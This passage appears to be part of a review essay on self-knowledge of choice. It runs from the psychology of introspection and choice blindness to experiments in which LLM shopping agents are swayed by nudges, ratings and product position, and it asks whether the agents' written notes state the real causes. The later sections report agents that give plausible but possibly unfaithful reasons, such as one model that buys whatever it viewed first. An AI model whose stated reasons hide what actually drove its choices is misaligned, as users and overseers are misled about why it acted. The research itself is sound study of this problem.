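MacCoun had found something similar with 146 students, who either rated 32 people or acted as observers. The observers were much better informed than those in the applicant experiment, because each one read the same descriptions as a particular rater, in the same order, and saw every rating. Across all groups, the reports correlated .35 with the actual influences on average, which is better than chance. But the raters were not reliably more accurate than their observers, and those who reported immediately did no better than those who waited a week. Telling raters in advance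 to pay attention to how they judged people made no reliable difference. The groups were small, though, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage.

By contrast, Wright and Rip (1981) asked teenagers and their parents to rank colleges, and found that participants described their own priorities more accurately than their family members did. According to Johansson and colleagues, the empirical debate soon stalled, with inconclusive results on several levels.

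### Content and process

Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people have some special knowledge of themselves. They distinguished the content of the mind, which people can report, from its processes, which perhaps they can't. Content includes what someone is paying attention to, their sensations, emotions and plans, and the intermediate results of their thinking.

People can mistake an intermediate result of their thinking for the process that produced it. When an acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson was asked how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, he said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He had reported a real step, but not how his uncle's name came to mind. Similarly, a shopper may correctly remember thinking "that's too expensive" without knowing what made the price seem high.

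Access to content can still give people an advantage over observers. Someone may know that they loathe being slapped on the back, and so understand why they walked out of a car showroom. They may know that they never noticed the sale sign, or that they came in looking for a gift. They may also belong to a group whose tastes the observer doesn't share. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, an 18-year-old says correctly that a loud band made a party better, while a 40-year-old would expect the opposite. Nisbett and Wilson regarded all these advantages as knowledge of content. They also warned that something vivid but irrelevant can mislead the person who experienced it.

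Nisbett and Wilson's account is weak here because they never defined a process. Smith and Miller suspected another circular argument, in which an accurate report counts as content and an inaccurate one as a failure to report process. White added that any process can be divided endlessly into smaller ones. Nisbett and Ross later avoided the word by asking whether people are aware that a particular response depends on a particular factor, which is easier to test.

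### Reports made during a task

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) based their account of verbal reports on what a person still holds in memory when they answer. In their model, short-term memory holds whatever someone is attending to, perhaps four items at once, and people can report these items directly. Some items pass into long-term memory, where they are harder to retrieve, and the rest are lost. Instant recognition and well-practised habits mostly bypass short-term memory, so they leave little or nothing to report.

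The most reliable reports come from people who think aloud as they work, followed by those who say what they remember immediately afterwards. Thinking aloud may slow people down, but according to Ericsson and Simon it doesn't change the course of their thoughts, because they only voice what they are already attending to. People often don't attend to their reasons while they act, though, so when asked for an explanation they often have to infer one. Being asked during the task can also change how they do it.

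The wording of a question matters too. If an interviewer asks "Did you compare the prices?", a shopper could say yes because people generally compare prices. An unprompted answer like "This one's three dollars more than the blue one, and I don't need the lid" is more convincing.

Ericsson and Simon applied the model to the studies Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed. Many of the questions came too late, or gave people enough background to answer without consulting their memories. Others were about something that had never been in memory, such as how a reader would have reacted to a story with a passage missing. The model predicts poor answers in such cases. But the studies rarely recorded what people had been attending to, and Ericsson and Simon admitted they could only speculate about what better questions would have revealed.

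Their own positive evidence comes mostly from simpler tasks. In an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell (1963), people stated a rule before placing each card, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Reports given at the time can therefore match behaviour very closely. But Nisbett and Wilson would expect accuracy when people sort cards by a rule, since the rule is plausible and easy to bring to mind.

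Thinking aloud also leaves things out. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol, a record of someone thinking aloud, is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". In *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, Hurlburt (1990) doubts that speech can capture even conscious thought. Hurlburt's volunteers described what they were experiencing when a beeper sounded, and sometimes needed half an hour to describe one second. They often reported several simultaneous experiences, such as an image alongside words, which a single stream of speech can't convey.

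An incomplete report can still reveal an influence that the speaker would never name. A shopper who compared the stockings in sequence might have said aloud, "This one's no worse than the last, so I'll go with this." She wouldn't have mentioned position, but a listener could have inferred that the order of the stockings would affect her choice.

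## How accurate are people about their choices in later experiments?

In 2006 Johansson and colleagues complained that no research programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, and offered their own method, choice blindness, to fill the gap. In this method, which began as a card trick, the researcher secretly gives people something they didn't choose and asks why they chose it. Others have since tried similar swaps on language models.

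Researchers could tell from the stocking study that some shoppers had left out an influence, but not which ones. After a swap, the researcher knows what each person really chose and can sometimes show that a particular person's reason is false.

### Swapped faces

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards, each with a second card hidden behind it that showed the other face, and the participant pointed to one. The experimenter then laid the cards down and, on three of the 15 pairs, slid the hidden card across the table while covering the original with a sleeve. On those three pairs, the participant picked up a picture of the face they had rejected and explained why they had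 chosen it.

People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) immediately, and at most 26% when those they identified afterwards are included. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at the faces. Unlimited time helped a little, but even with it, people comparing faces that looked quite different immediately noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap if someone had tried it.

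Some of the participants' reasons could apply only to the new face, as when one who had picked a blonde woman said he had chosen her for her dark hair. Others could apply only to the original, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. That may well have been the real reason, but the person failed to notice that it didn't fit the new picture. Many reasons, such as "She has a nice face", could apply to either picture, so they may be invented or may be why the participant chose the first woman.

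Independent raters found the reasons people gave for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons they gave for real choices. *How something can be said*, a chapter of Johansson's 2006 thesis, reports a more thorough comparison of hesitations, laughter, word length, pronouns and many other features. Two of about 50 comparisons were statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce. A statistical analysis of word meanings found no difference either.

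A listener therefore can't tell from the wording whether a reason belongs to a choice the speaker made. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that people also confabulate most of their reasons for real choices. The similar wording doesn't establish this, because a true reason and an invented one can use the same words when both draw on what people generally like in a face. The experiment tests whether people keep track of what they chose, and is only indirect evidence about how well they know why they chose it.

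### Jam and tea

Unfamiliar faces are hard to describe and easy to forget, and the choice between them had no consequences. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) moved the experiment to a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, where they posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jams and teas. Each of 180 customers tasted two jams and smelled two teas, and the researchers swapped either the jams or the teas.

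Each jar was two containers glued bottom to bottom, with a lid at each end and a different jam in each half. After the customer tasted from a jar, the experimenter closed it and turned it over while putting it back. When the customer tasted their favourite again and explained the choice, the jam was the one they had rejected.

Customers objected straight away in about 14% of the swapped trials. In another 6 or 7%, they said at the end that they had noticed something. In about 12%, they remarked that the sample seemed stronger, weaker or sweeter the second time, without realising that it was a different product. Even when Hall and colleagues counted all of these as detections, customers missed two thirds of the swaps. They missed more than half when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Hall and colleagues published how often customers noticed the swaps but not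 what they said about the jam, so the best examples of stated reasons still come from the research with faces.

Customers found the samples fairly easy to tell apart, rating the ease of distinguishing them on a ten-point scale at an average of 7.3 for jam and 8.0 for tea. An unnoticed swap didn't make people less sure of their choice. Hall and colleagues had also promised half of the customers the jam or tea they chose as a gift, expecting this to make them more careful. The promise made no difference to the detection rate for jam, but for tea the rate was 20% among people promised a gift and 46% among the rest.

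The tea result has two possible explanations. Hall and colleagues thought it more likely that some customers without a gift claimed to notice a swap they had missed. The other possibility is that customers who were about to receive free tea were reluctant to complain about it, in which case at least some of those who seemed to miss the swap had noticed it.

Hall and colleagues answered this concern by noting that they told customers about the trick before asking whether they had noticed it, so anyone wanting to save face had a reason to say yes. Many customers seemed astonished instead. Hall and colleagues also argued that customers who were hiding a suspicion should have rated themselves less sure of their choice, and they hadn't. But a confidence rating is also a self-report, and a customer who kept quiet about a swap out of politeness might have overstated their confidence for the same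 reason.

### Noticing and keeping quiet

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first of two experiments, 41 people looked at pairs of colour photographs on a computer and picked the one they thought more beautiful in each pair. On eight of the 30 trials, the computer then showed the rejected photograph as their choice. They looked at it for five seconds before explaining why they had picked it.

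Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps, showed them all the pairs and asked which ones had been swapped. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and wrongly picked about 3% of the other pairs. Their pupils had also widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not they mentioned the swap.

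Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap during the task, but afterwards they identified as many swaps as everyone else. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants who had mentioned only some of the swaps more often said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made a mistake.

The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as the original had, with 23 participants. They mentioned 60% of the swaps, but this time later identified only 29% of the rest. They also wrongly identified about 9% of the unswapped pairs as swapped, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses. Participants' pupils widened even for swaps they neither mentioned nor identified later.

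Grassi and colleagues regard the pupil data as objective evidence that people noticed. But pupils can respond to things a person isn't aware of. In an earlier eye-tracking study, Pärnamets and colleagues found the same pupil widening and attributed it to mental effort without awareness.

There is a similar dispute about confidence. For *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) secretly altered people's answers to an online political survey in Argentina. Participants accepted 55% of the altered answers, but they were less confident in those answers than in their real ones. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. But the altered answers were also close to the middle of the scale, and people may be less sure of a lukewarm opinion even when it is their own.

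Participants' comments afterwards are better evidence of awareness, although someone who has just learned about the swaps may work out which pictures they would never have picked. In the photograph experiment, 30 of the 41 people mentioned the wrong pictures before the researchers explained anything, so they can't all have relied on the explanation to identify them.

### What is left of choice blindness?

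If we count a swap as noticed when people either mentioned it or identified it later, they missed 7% of the swapped photographs and 26% of the swapped faces. Both figures are far below the roughly three quarters Johansson and colleagues reported. The comparison isn't quite fair, because eight swaps give people more chances to become suspicious than three do. In the photograph experiment, only 24% of participants mentioned the first swap, though 76% identified it later.

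Grassi and colleagues also used no sleight of hand, and they accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments that do. Someone who picks up what looks like the card they just pointed to has strong evidence that they chose it, and may decide that their memory is wrong. So some of the supermarket customers probably did miss the swap, but nobody has measured how many noticed it and kept quiet.

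People notice more when they care about the matter. Rieznik and colleagues also questioned 56 people on the street in Buenos Aires a week before a presidential election, and secretly reversed some of their written answers. The more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to catch the change. Those who caught one assumed they had made a mistake on the form. No one changed their mind about whom to vote for, even after the experimenter added up the altered answers and told them the result favoured the other candidate.

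People can also accept a false answer without losing their real one. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how likeable 20 faces were, then moved three of each person's ratings by three points on a ten-point scale. People objected to about 41% of the changes. When the researchers later asked for the original ratings, participants gave the altered number only about 3% of the time. They may have been judging the faces again rather than remembering their ratings, but either way they had kept their original opinion.

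People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong action. This suggests that people sometimes judge a result by what they remember doing rather than by what they like.

Eight of the ten silent participants in the photograph experiment said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen even though they had noticed it was the wrong one. They were doing what they thought the task required and didn't believe what they were saying, so this isn't confabulation as Bortolotti defines it. But the listener still heard a plausible reason for a choice the speaker hadn't made, so asking for a reason can produce an unfaithful one even when the speaker knows it is unfaithful.

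### One hundred choices between homes

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested whether people know why they choose by measuring what drove participants' choices and comparing it with what the participants reported. They ran five studies with 1,144 people. In two, each person made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent, described in a table by the same nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A third study used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The last two studies tested observers.

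The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. After the last choice, each person rated how much they had cared about each attribute, from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices". They also said which attributes they had considered and which one had mattered most.

Morris and colleagues then estimated each person's actual attribute weights from the choices alone. The standard model gives every attribute a weight between −1 and 1, multiplies it by the home's score on that attribute, and adds up the results. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality a weight of 0.20, and everything else zero. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 and 0.9:

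- Value of A = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.64
- Value of B = 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.48

The model allows for people sometimes choosing the option they value less. It converts the difference in value into a probability with the formula P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))), where V_A and V_B are the values of the two options and β describes how consistently the person follows them. If β is 5, this person has a 69% chance of choosing home A. A computer fits the model by searching for the weights and the value of β that best account for the person's 100 choices.

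People often take shortcuts, so Morris and colleagues also fitted versions of the model in which a person looks at only one attribute, counts every relevant attribute equally, or registers which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Some shortcuts can be combined, giving six possible methods, including full weighing. The researchers calculated how probable each method was for each person and used those probabilities to average the fitted weights across the methods. In tests on simulated choosers with known weights, the procedure recovered those weights almost perfectly.

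Only 40% of participants used the full weighing method. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, which may be one reason they found people less accurate.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
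| Share who named their method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the participants in the home studies based their choices on a single attribute, compared with 15% in the film study. Someone who looks only at size, and says so, gets a correlation of 1, which does show self-knowledge, but of an easy kind. Excluding these participants lowers the average correlations only slightly.

People might also score well just by knowing which attributes they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues kept only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the average correlations were .71 and .80 for homes and .42 for films. People could therefore distinguish among the attributes that mattered most to them, though much less precisely for films.

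Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. They identified the right method much more often than the one time in six expected from guessing, but more than half in every study got it wrong. For example, a person may know that size mattered most without knowing whether a slightly larger home counted for less than a much larger one.

Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of .44 between reported and fitted weights. Three predicted .80, the highest forecast. Senior faculty were the furthest off, predicting .32 on average. The experts' average forecast for naming the method was 36%, which was almost exactly right.

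### Did the choosers know more than observers?

To check whether the choosers had inside knowledge, Morris and colleagues used a demanding version of the observer test. They paired each of 421 observers with someone from the first home study or the film study. The observer clicked through all 100 of that person's choices, seeing the options and which one the person picked, and then answered the same questions on the person's behalf. Unlike the original choosers, observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

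The choosers still did better. For homes, their average correlation was .80, compared with about .63 for observers, and for films it was .57 against about .32. They were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the right method, although the evidence for this is weaker. MacCoun had given observers similar information in the 1980s and found no reliable advantage for the people making the judgments, but his groups were much smaller.

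Choosers might have drawn on private knowledge of their own tastes without observing how they decided. A person who has always hated small flats can recall that dislike and report that size mattered. Morris and colleagues found little sign that choosers relied on such knowledge. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers similar to the chooser in age and background did no better than other observers. Neither result rules the possibility out, since two people of the same age and background can have quite different tastes.

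Accuracy also varied from person to person, from near perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers couldn't explain most of the variation. People who described themselves as introspective were no more accurate than anyone else. So neither the average of .80 nor a person's belief in their self-knowledge is a good guide to how far to trust that person.

### How can both this result and the 1977 result be true?

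Morris and colleagues gave people almost ideal conditions for reporting their reasons. The table listed the attributes that could have influenced their choices, each one was a sensible reason to rent a home, and participants saw them 100 times. This meets most of Nisbett and Wilson's conditions for an accurate report. However, Nisbett and Wilson expected people to make errors when there were other plausible reasons, and here people did well even though each attribute had eight plausible rivals.

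The four pairs of stockings, by contrast, were identical, so shoppers had no differences to report. Their choices were affected by the pairs' position, which few people would regard as a reason. Position could influence choices much less in the home studies, because the researchers made sure that the two homes differed substantially on every attribute.

No one asked people about position, either. Morris and colleagues randomised which home appeared on which side, didn't include side in their model, and excluded people who chose the same side on more than 80% of trials. These precautions make sense for measuring attribute weights, but they mean the study couldn't show whether people know about a milder preference for one side.

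Suppose a participant cares mostly about size but picks the right-hand home whenever two homes seem about equally good. The right-hand home is sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, so this habit would add some noise to the fitted weights without consistently raising or lowering any of them. The participant could report all nine weights accurately but, like the shoppers, fail to mention that position affected their choices.

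So the two findings mostly concern different errors. Morris and colleagues found that people are good at saying how much each listed factor counted. Nisbett and Wilson found that people leave out unlisted factors that don't sound like reasons. In the power saw and messy crib studies, people also credited a factor that made no difference, but the researchers had suggested that factor, and each participant had met it only once.

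Well-informed observers did not match people's accuracy about their own choices. If people worked out their reasons from the same general beliefs that anyone else has, the observers should have done just as well. This result counts against the broad claim that people know no more about their choices than an outsider does.

Nisbett and Wilson did allow that people have special knowledge of their own plans. Someone who thinks "I'll just take the bigger one" and does so can report the plan without observing the mental processes behind it.

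Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that people miss some mental processes only because they aren't attending to them. The title refers to an experiment in which people absorbed in a task fail to see a gorilla walk through the scene. On this view, a shopper could have noticed herself favouring the last pair of stockings if she had been watching for it. Morris describes the evidence as mostly indirect. Much of it comes from therapy and meditation, where it is hard to check whether people's new insights are true.

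Morris and colleagues propose testing this directly by adding subtle visual cues that are known to alter how people weigh attributes, then asking people how their choices changed. If people could describe an effect they had no reason to expect, neither common sense nor a plan made in advance would easily explain their accuracy.

### When giving reasons changes the choice

Telling people to pay attention may also change how they choose. Participants who expect to monitor themselves might adopt a simpler rule, which would be easier to report. In Beauvois and Cambon's experiment, the students who memorised the file gave more accurate reports because their judgments had changed, not their explanations. Morris and colleagues gave everyone the same instruction, so their study can't show whether it changed how participants chose.

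The best-known evidence that giving reasons can alter a judgment comes from another jam study. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams selected using expert ratings from the magazine *Consumer Reports*. About half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The others answered questions on an unrelated subject. On average, the ratings of students who hadn't given reasons correlated .55 with the experts' ratings, compared with .11 for those who had.

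Wilson and Schooler thought that the students had written down reasons that were plausible and easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam was, and had then changed their opinions to match. Those reasons may have had little to do with how much the students had enjoyed the jam at first. But students who disagreed with the experts weren't necessarily wrong about their own taste, and with so few students the size of the difference is uncertain.

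A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues dealt with the first problem. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it a few weeks later. In *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) similarly found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how appealing advertisements were, but better at estimating unknown quantities, where step-by-step reasoning helps. The harm therefore seems to depend on the task and to be most likely where people's preferences are hard to put into words.

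If Wilson and Schooler were right, a reason that starts as a guess can become accurate. A student who writes that a jam is too runny, and then rates it lower because she wrote that, has correctly stated the reason for her rating. She might have rated the jam differently if she hadn't been asked for reasons.

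## What drives an AI agent's choice of product, and do its notes say so?

Researchers can find out what drives an AI agent's choices much more easily than what drives a person's, because they can give the agent the same shopping task thousands of times and change one detail of the page between runs. The agent starts each run with no memory of the last one, so it can shop both with and without a sale sign. Nisbett and Ross pointed out that people rarely do both.

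### Editing the page in transit

Cherep and colleagues built ABxLab, software that sits between an agent and a shopping site. When the agent opens a product page, ABxLab changes some of the text before the agent sees it, for example by altering a price or adding "This product is a best seller!" under the title. The added line is a nudge, a cue that shifts choices without removing any option.

In their main experiment, Cherep and colleagues gave each agent two products open in separate browser tabs and told it to add the best one to the cart. They used 50 pairs of products from a practice shop with a realistic catalogue. The products in each pair belonged to the same category, their ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100, and the more expensive one cost at most 50% more. Each of ten nudges appeared on the first product, the second, or neither, which gives 1,500 set-ups. Across this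 experiment and several variations, they tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials.

They analysed the results with regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several factors. Each trial gives two rows of data, one per product, marked 1 if the agent bought it and 0 if it didn't. The regression estimates how much more likely the agent is to buy a product that is cheaper, better rated, nudged or viewed first. Since the agent buys exactly one of the two, an effect of 60 percentage points means it buys the favoured product about 80% of the time and the other about 20%, if everything else balances out.

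The nudge effects are easy to interpret because the same product appears both with and without a nudge. The effects of ratings and prices are harder to interpret, since a better-rated headset may also have a better description. Cherep and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and then again after editing the prices to match as well. Agents then no longer clearly favoured the product that had originally been cheaper, so they had apparently been responding to the price itself and not to some other difference between the products.

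### Ratings, prices and nudges

The table shows the effects in percentage points for five of the models and for people, using the original pairs. A negative number means the factor made a purchase less likely.

| | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Viewed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | −2.0 |
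| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.7 | −35.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 88.8 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 |

For most models, the rating mattered more than anything else. When the ratings were equal, price often became the main factor. Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product, for instance, rose from 30 points to 93. The size of the price difference mattered much less than which product was cheaper, and even doubling the price of one product had only a modest effect. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents follow something like a simple rule, comparing ratings first, then prices, then nudges.

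When ratings and prices were equal, nudges shifted most models' choices by 10 to 60 percentage points. The strongest nudge was a line naming the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second, and it worked even for products few people want two of, such as a mirror, which agents became about 45 points more likely to choose.

The human figures come from 30 people who made 50 choices each. Only the nudge effect was statistically significant, and Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more susceptible than people. But the comparison is between many runs of one model and 30 people with different tastes. If one person always buys the cheaper product and another always buys the more expensive one, price decides all their choices but has no average effect. Such differences in taste may partly explain the low human figures.

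Relying on ratings is not necessarily a mistake, and it may make an agent's stated reasons more faithful. When an agent built on GPT-5 writes that it chose a product for its higher rating, it is naming the factor that most often decides its choices.

### The model that bought what it saw first

By contrast, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, bought the product it viewed first roughly 95% of the time. It favoured that product by 89 percentage points in the original pairs and by 93 when ratings and prices matched. Ratings, prices and nudges had no detectable effect on its choices.

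This is the nearest parallel to the stocking study, and the effect is much stronger. Unlike the shoppers, GPT-4.1 Nano was choosing between products that differed in price and rating, but those differences hardly affected what it bought. If it had cited a product's rating as its reason for buying, the rationale would have been plausible but almost certainly unfaithful, because a worse rating would rarely have changed the purchase.

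Newell and Shanks's objection to the stocking study also applies here, since viewing order may have worked through some more immediate cause. The agent might have read both pages and preferred the first, or it might have bought the product already on the screen without opening the other tab. An agent's trajectory, unlike a shopper's memory, records every switch between tabs, so it could show which happened. In both cases, opening the tabs in the other order would have changed what the agent bought.

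Other models showed milder position effects, which are changes in choice caused only by where or when an option appears. These effects tended to grow when the products were more similar. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no order effect with the original pairs, but it favoured the second product by 47 points when ratings and prices matched. Most models also favoured the second product in the matched pairs. Antony's point about the stockings, that people without a good reason to prefer one option have none to report, may therefore also apply to agents.

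GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 showed no clear order effect in the matched pairs. But in a smaller test with three products, both avoided the first product listed by about 31 points, so a model that seems unaffected by order in one layout may be affected by it in another.

### When the user states a preference

Agents in the main experiment had to decide for themselves what "best" meant. Cherep and colleagues also gave six models a sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts." Agents almost stopped responding to expert endorsements when they were told that the user distrusted experts. If they were told that the user valued experts highly, they followed the endorsement nearly every time and mostly disregarded price and rating. Cherep and colleagues compare these sentences to switches rather than fine adjustments.

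A user's stated preference probably makes a faithful rationale more likely. If the user says they have a tight budget and the agent buys the cheapest headset "because you're on a tight budget", the user's statement has shaped both the choice and the reason given for it. Common-sense theories probably shaped both in the same way for Beauvois and Cambon's memorisers.

However, the published effects of these profiles cover nudges, ratings and prices, but not the order in which products are listed. An agent might follow the budget instruction when prices differ, choose by position when products are nearly tied, and still cite the budget as its reason.

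### Do the notes name the same factors?

Cherep and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, judge from the agents' reasoning and notes which factors each agent mentioned and which had decided its choice. The options were price, rating, nudge and "other". The mentions roughly matched the effects the experiments had measured, but the suspected rule of rating, then price, then nudge was hard to see in the texts.

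Mentioning a factor in the notes is weak evidence that it drove the choice, though. Agents had instructions to visit every tab and store useful information in their notes, so they would probably write down both prices whether or not they used them. The judge's verdicts on what had decided each choice are closer to stated reasons, but Cherep and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. One of their concerns is that the judge chose "other" so often that it may have misread the texts.

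The judge had no category for order. If GPT-4.1 Nano had written that it would buy the headset because the page was already open, the judge could only have counted this as "other", together with battery life and colour. The analysis therefore can't show whether any agent gave order as a reason, even though order was the one factor that clearly affected GPT-4.1 Nano's choices.

A match on average also doesn't show that any single rationale is faithful. Suppose ratings decide 60 of an agent's 100 purchases and price decides the other 40. If the agent cites ratings 60 times and price 40 times, the totals match perfectly. But it might have cited ratings for all 40 purchases that price decided, and price for 40 of the 60 that ratings decided. Only 20 rationales would then be correct. Nisbett and Wilson's awareness ratio had the same weakness.

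The match could also arise without self-knowledge. Reviews and buying guides often recommend choosing by rating and price, and a model that has learned from them may both choose that way and write that it did. Its rationales would then be right most of the time, for the same reason Nisbett and Bellows's readers were right about the applicant's intelligence. They would be wrong when the model's choice depended on something nobody recommends, such as the order of the tabs.

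The 30 people in the baseline experiment also wrote brief reasons for their choices. Scoring those reasons the same way would show whether people's explanations matched their choices any better than the agents' notes matched theirs.

Chatbots often display sources with their product recommendations, but *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, warns that no such list establishes which sources contributed to the advice. The audit also found that ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. A phrase like "if I had to buy just one" gives the reader no more information about what produced the advice, though it makes the advice sound like a personal judgment.

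### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a page resembling search results. Their simulator, ACES, shows an agent a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, randomly varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly added tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

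Their statistical model gives each product a score, which adds up the contributions of its position, tags, price, rating, reviews and general appeal. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(j) = e^(U_j) / (e^(U_1) + e^(U_2) + … + e^(U_8))

Here U_j is the score of product j. For GPT-4.1, being in the top row adds 1.045 to the score and being in the first column adds 1.122. A product at the top left therefore scores 2.167 more than an identical product at the bottom right, and the agent is almost nine times (e^2.167) as likely to buy it.

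The next table applies the formula to a page of eight identical products. If position had no effect, each place would get 12.5% of the purchases, and the bottom row would get 50%.

| | Top row, column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Whole bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 41% |

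All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 most favoured the top left, which was the position in the top row that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured least. An observer who knew only that agents prefer the top of the page, and not which model was choosing, would predict the particular choice badly.

Telling an agent to ignore position did little to remove these effects. Asking it to be price-sensitive made it respond more to price, but large position effects remained. A rationale that mentions only the user's wish for a low price could therefore omit a large influence on the choice. The effects also persisted when the agent received a plain ranked list of product data instead of a screenshot, so they don't depend on visual processing of the page.

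The ACES instructions required the agent to explain its reasoning before it bought anything. It had to state its main criteria, how each product met them, and any assumptions about the user. Writing down sensible criteria evidently did not prevent a product's position from influencing the choice.

Agents can misapply even a criterion they seem to hold sincerely. In one set of tests, eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the better-rated product in 29% of trials, and GPT-4.1 failed in 15%. If an agent wrote "I chose this one because it has the highest rating" after such a failure, the statement would be false about the product but, like Sylvia's reason, might still be faithful if the agent had misread the page.

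Knowledge of a model's habits can also go out of date. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Anyone still correcting for the old bias after the update would have corrected in the wrong direction.

### Newer models

Companies have since replaced the models tested in ABxLab and ACES, which all date from 2025 or earlier. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent used a web browser to buy six groceries for a dinner with friends, choosing between two products each time. The 3,600 agents made 21,600 choices in total.

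Some agents saw a neutral shop. For others, the shop preselected one product in each pair, which the agent could keep or change. Another group saw one product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Halimeh and colleagues varied which product received the nudge, so agents would choose the nudged product half the time if the nudge had no effect.

Preselecting a product multiplied the odds that an agent would choose it by 8.70, and the satisfaction label multiplied them by 37.24. If a product had a 50% chance of being chosen, preselection would raise that to about 90%, and the label would raise it to about 97%. Both nudges affected all six models, though the strength depended on the model's size and how much it reasoned before acting.

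Customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to buy milk, so an agent that followed the label could say so and be both plausible and faithful. A box the shop has already ticked is no reason to prefer a product, so an agent that kept the preselected bread would have to cite something else in its favour, such as its ingredients, or admit that it had left the choice as it was. An agent's rationale therefore seems likely to omit preselection, as well as position.

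When a nudge already wins 97% of choices, a stronger one can add at most three percentage points. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore measure influence in money. They add a sentence to one of two matched products, then raise that product's price until the agent chooses it only half the time. If the agent chooses it 60% of the time at an 8% premium and 40% at a 12% premium, they put the 50% point at a 10% premium, so the sentence is worth 10% of the price.

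In 113,472 trials, mostly with older models such as GPT-4o, six cues each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. One of the more valuable cues was "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", while the rival product had "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two sentences give the same information, so an agent that paid extra for the first product and gave its low return rate as the reason would be citing a difference that didn't exist.

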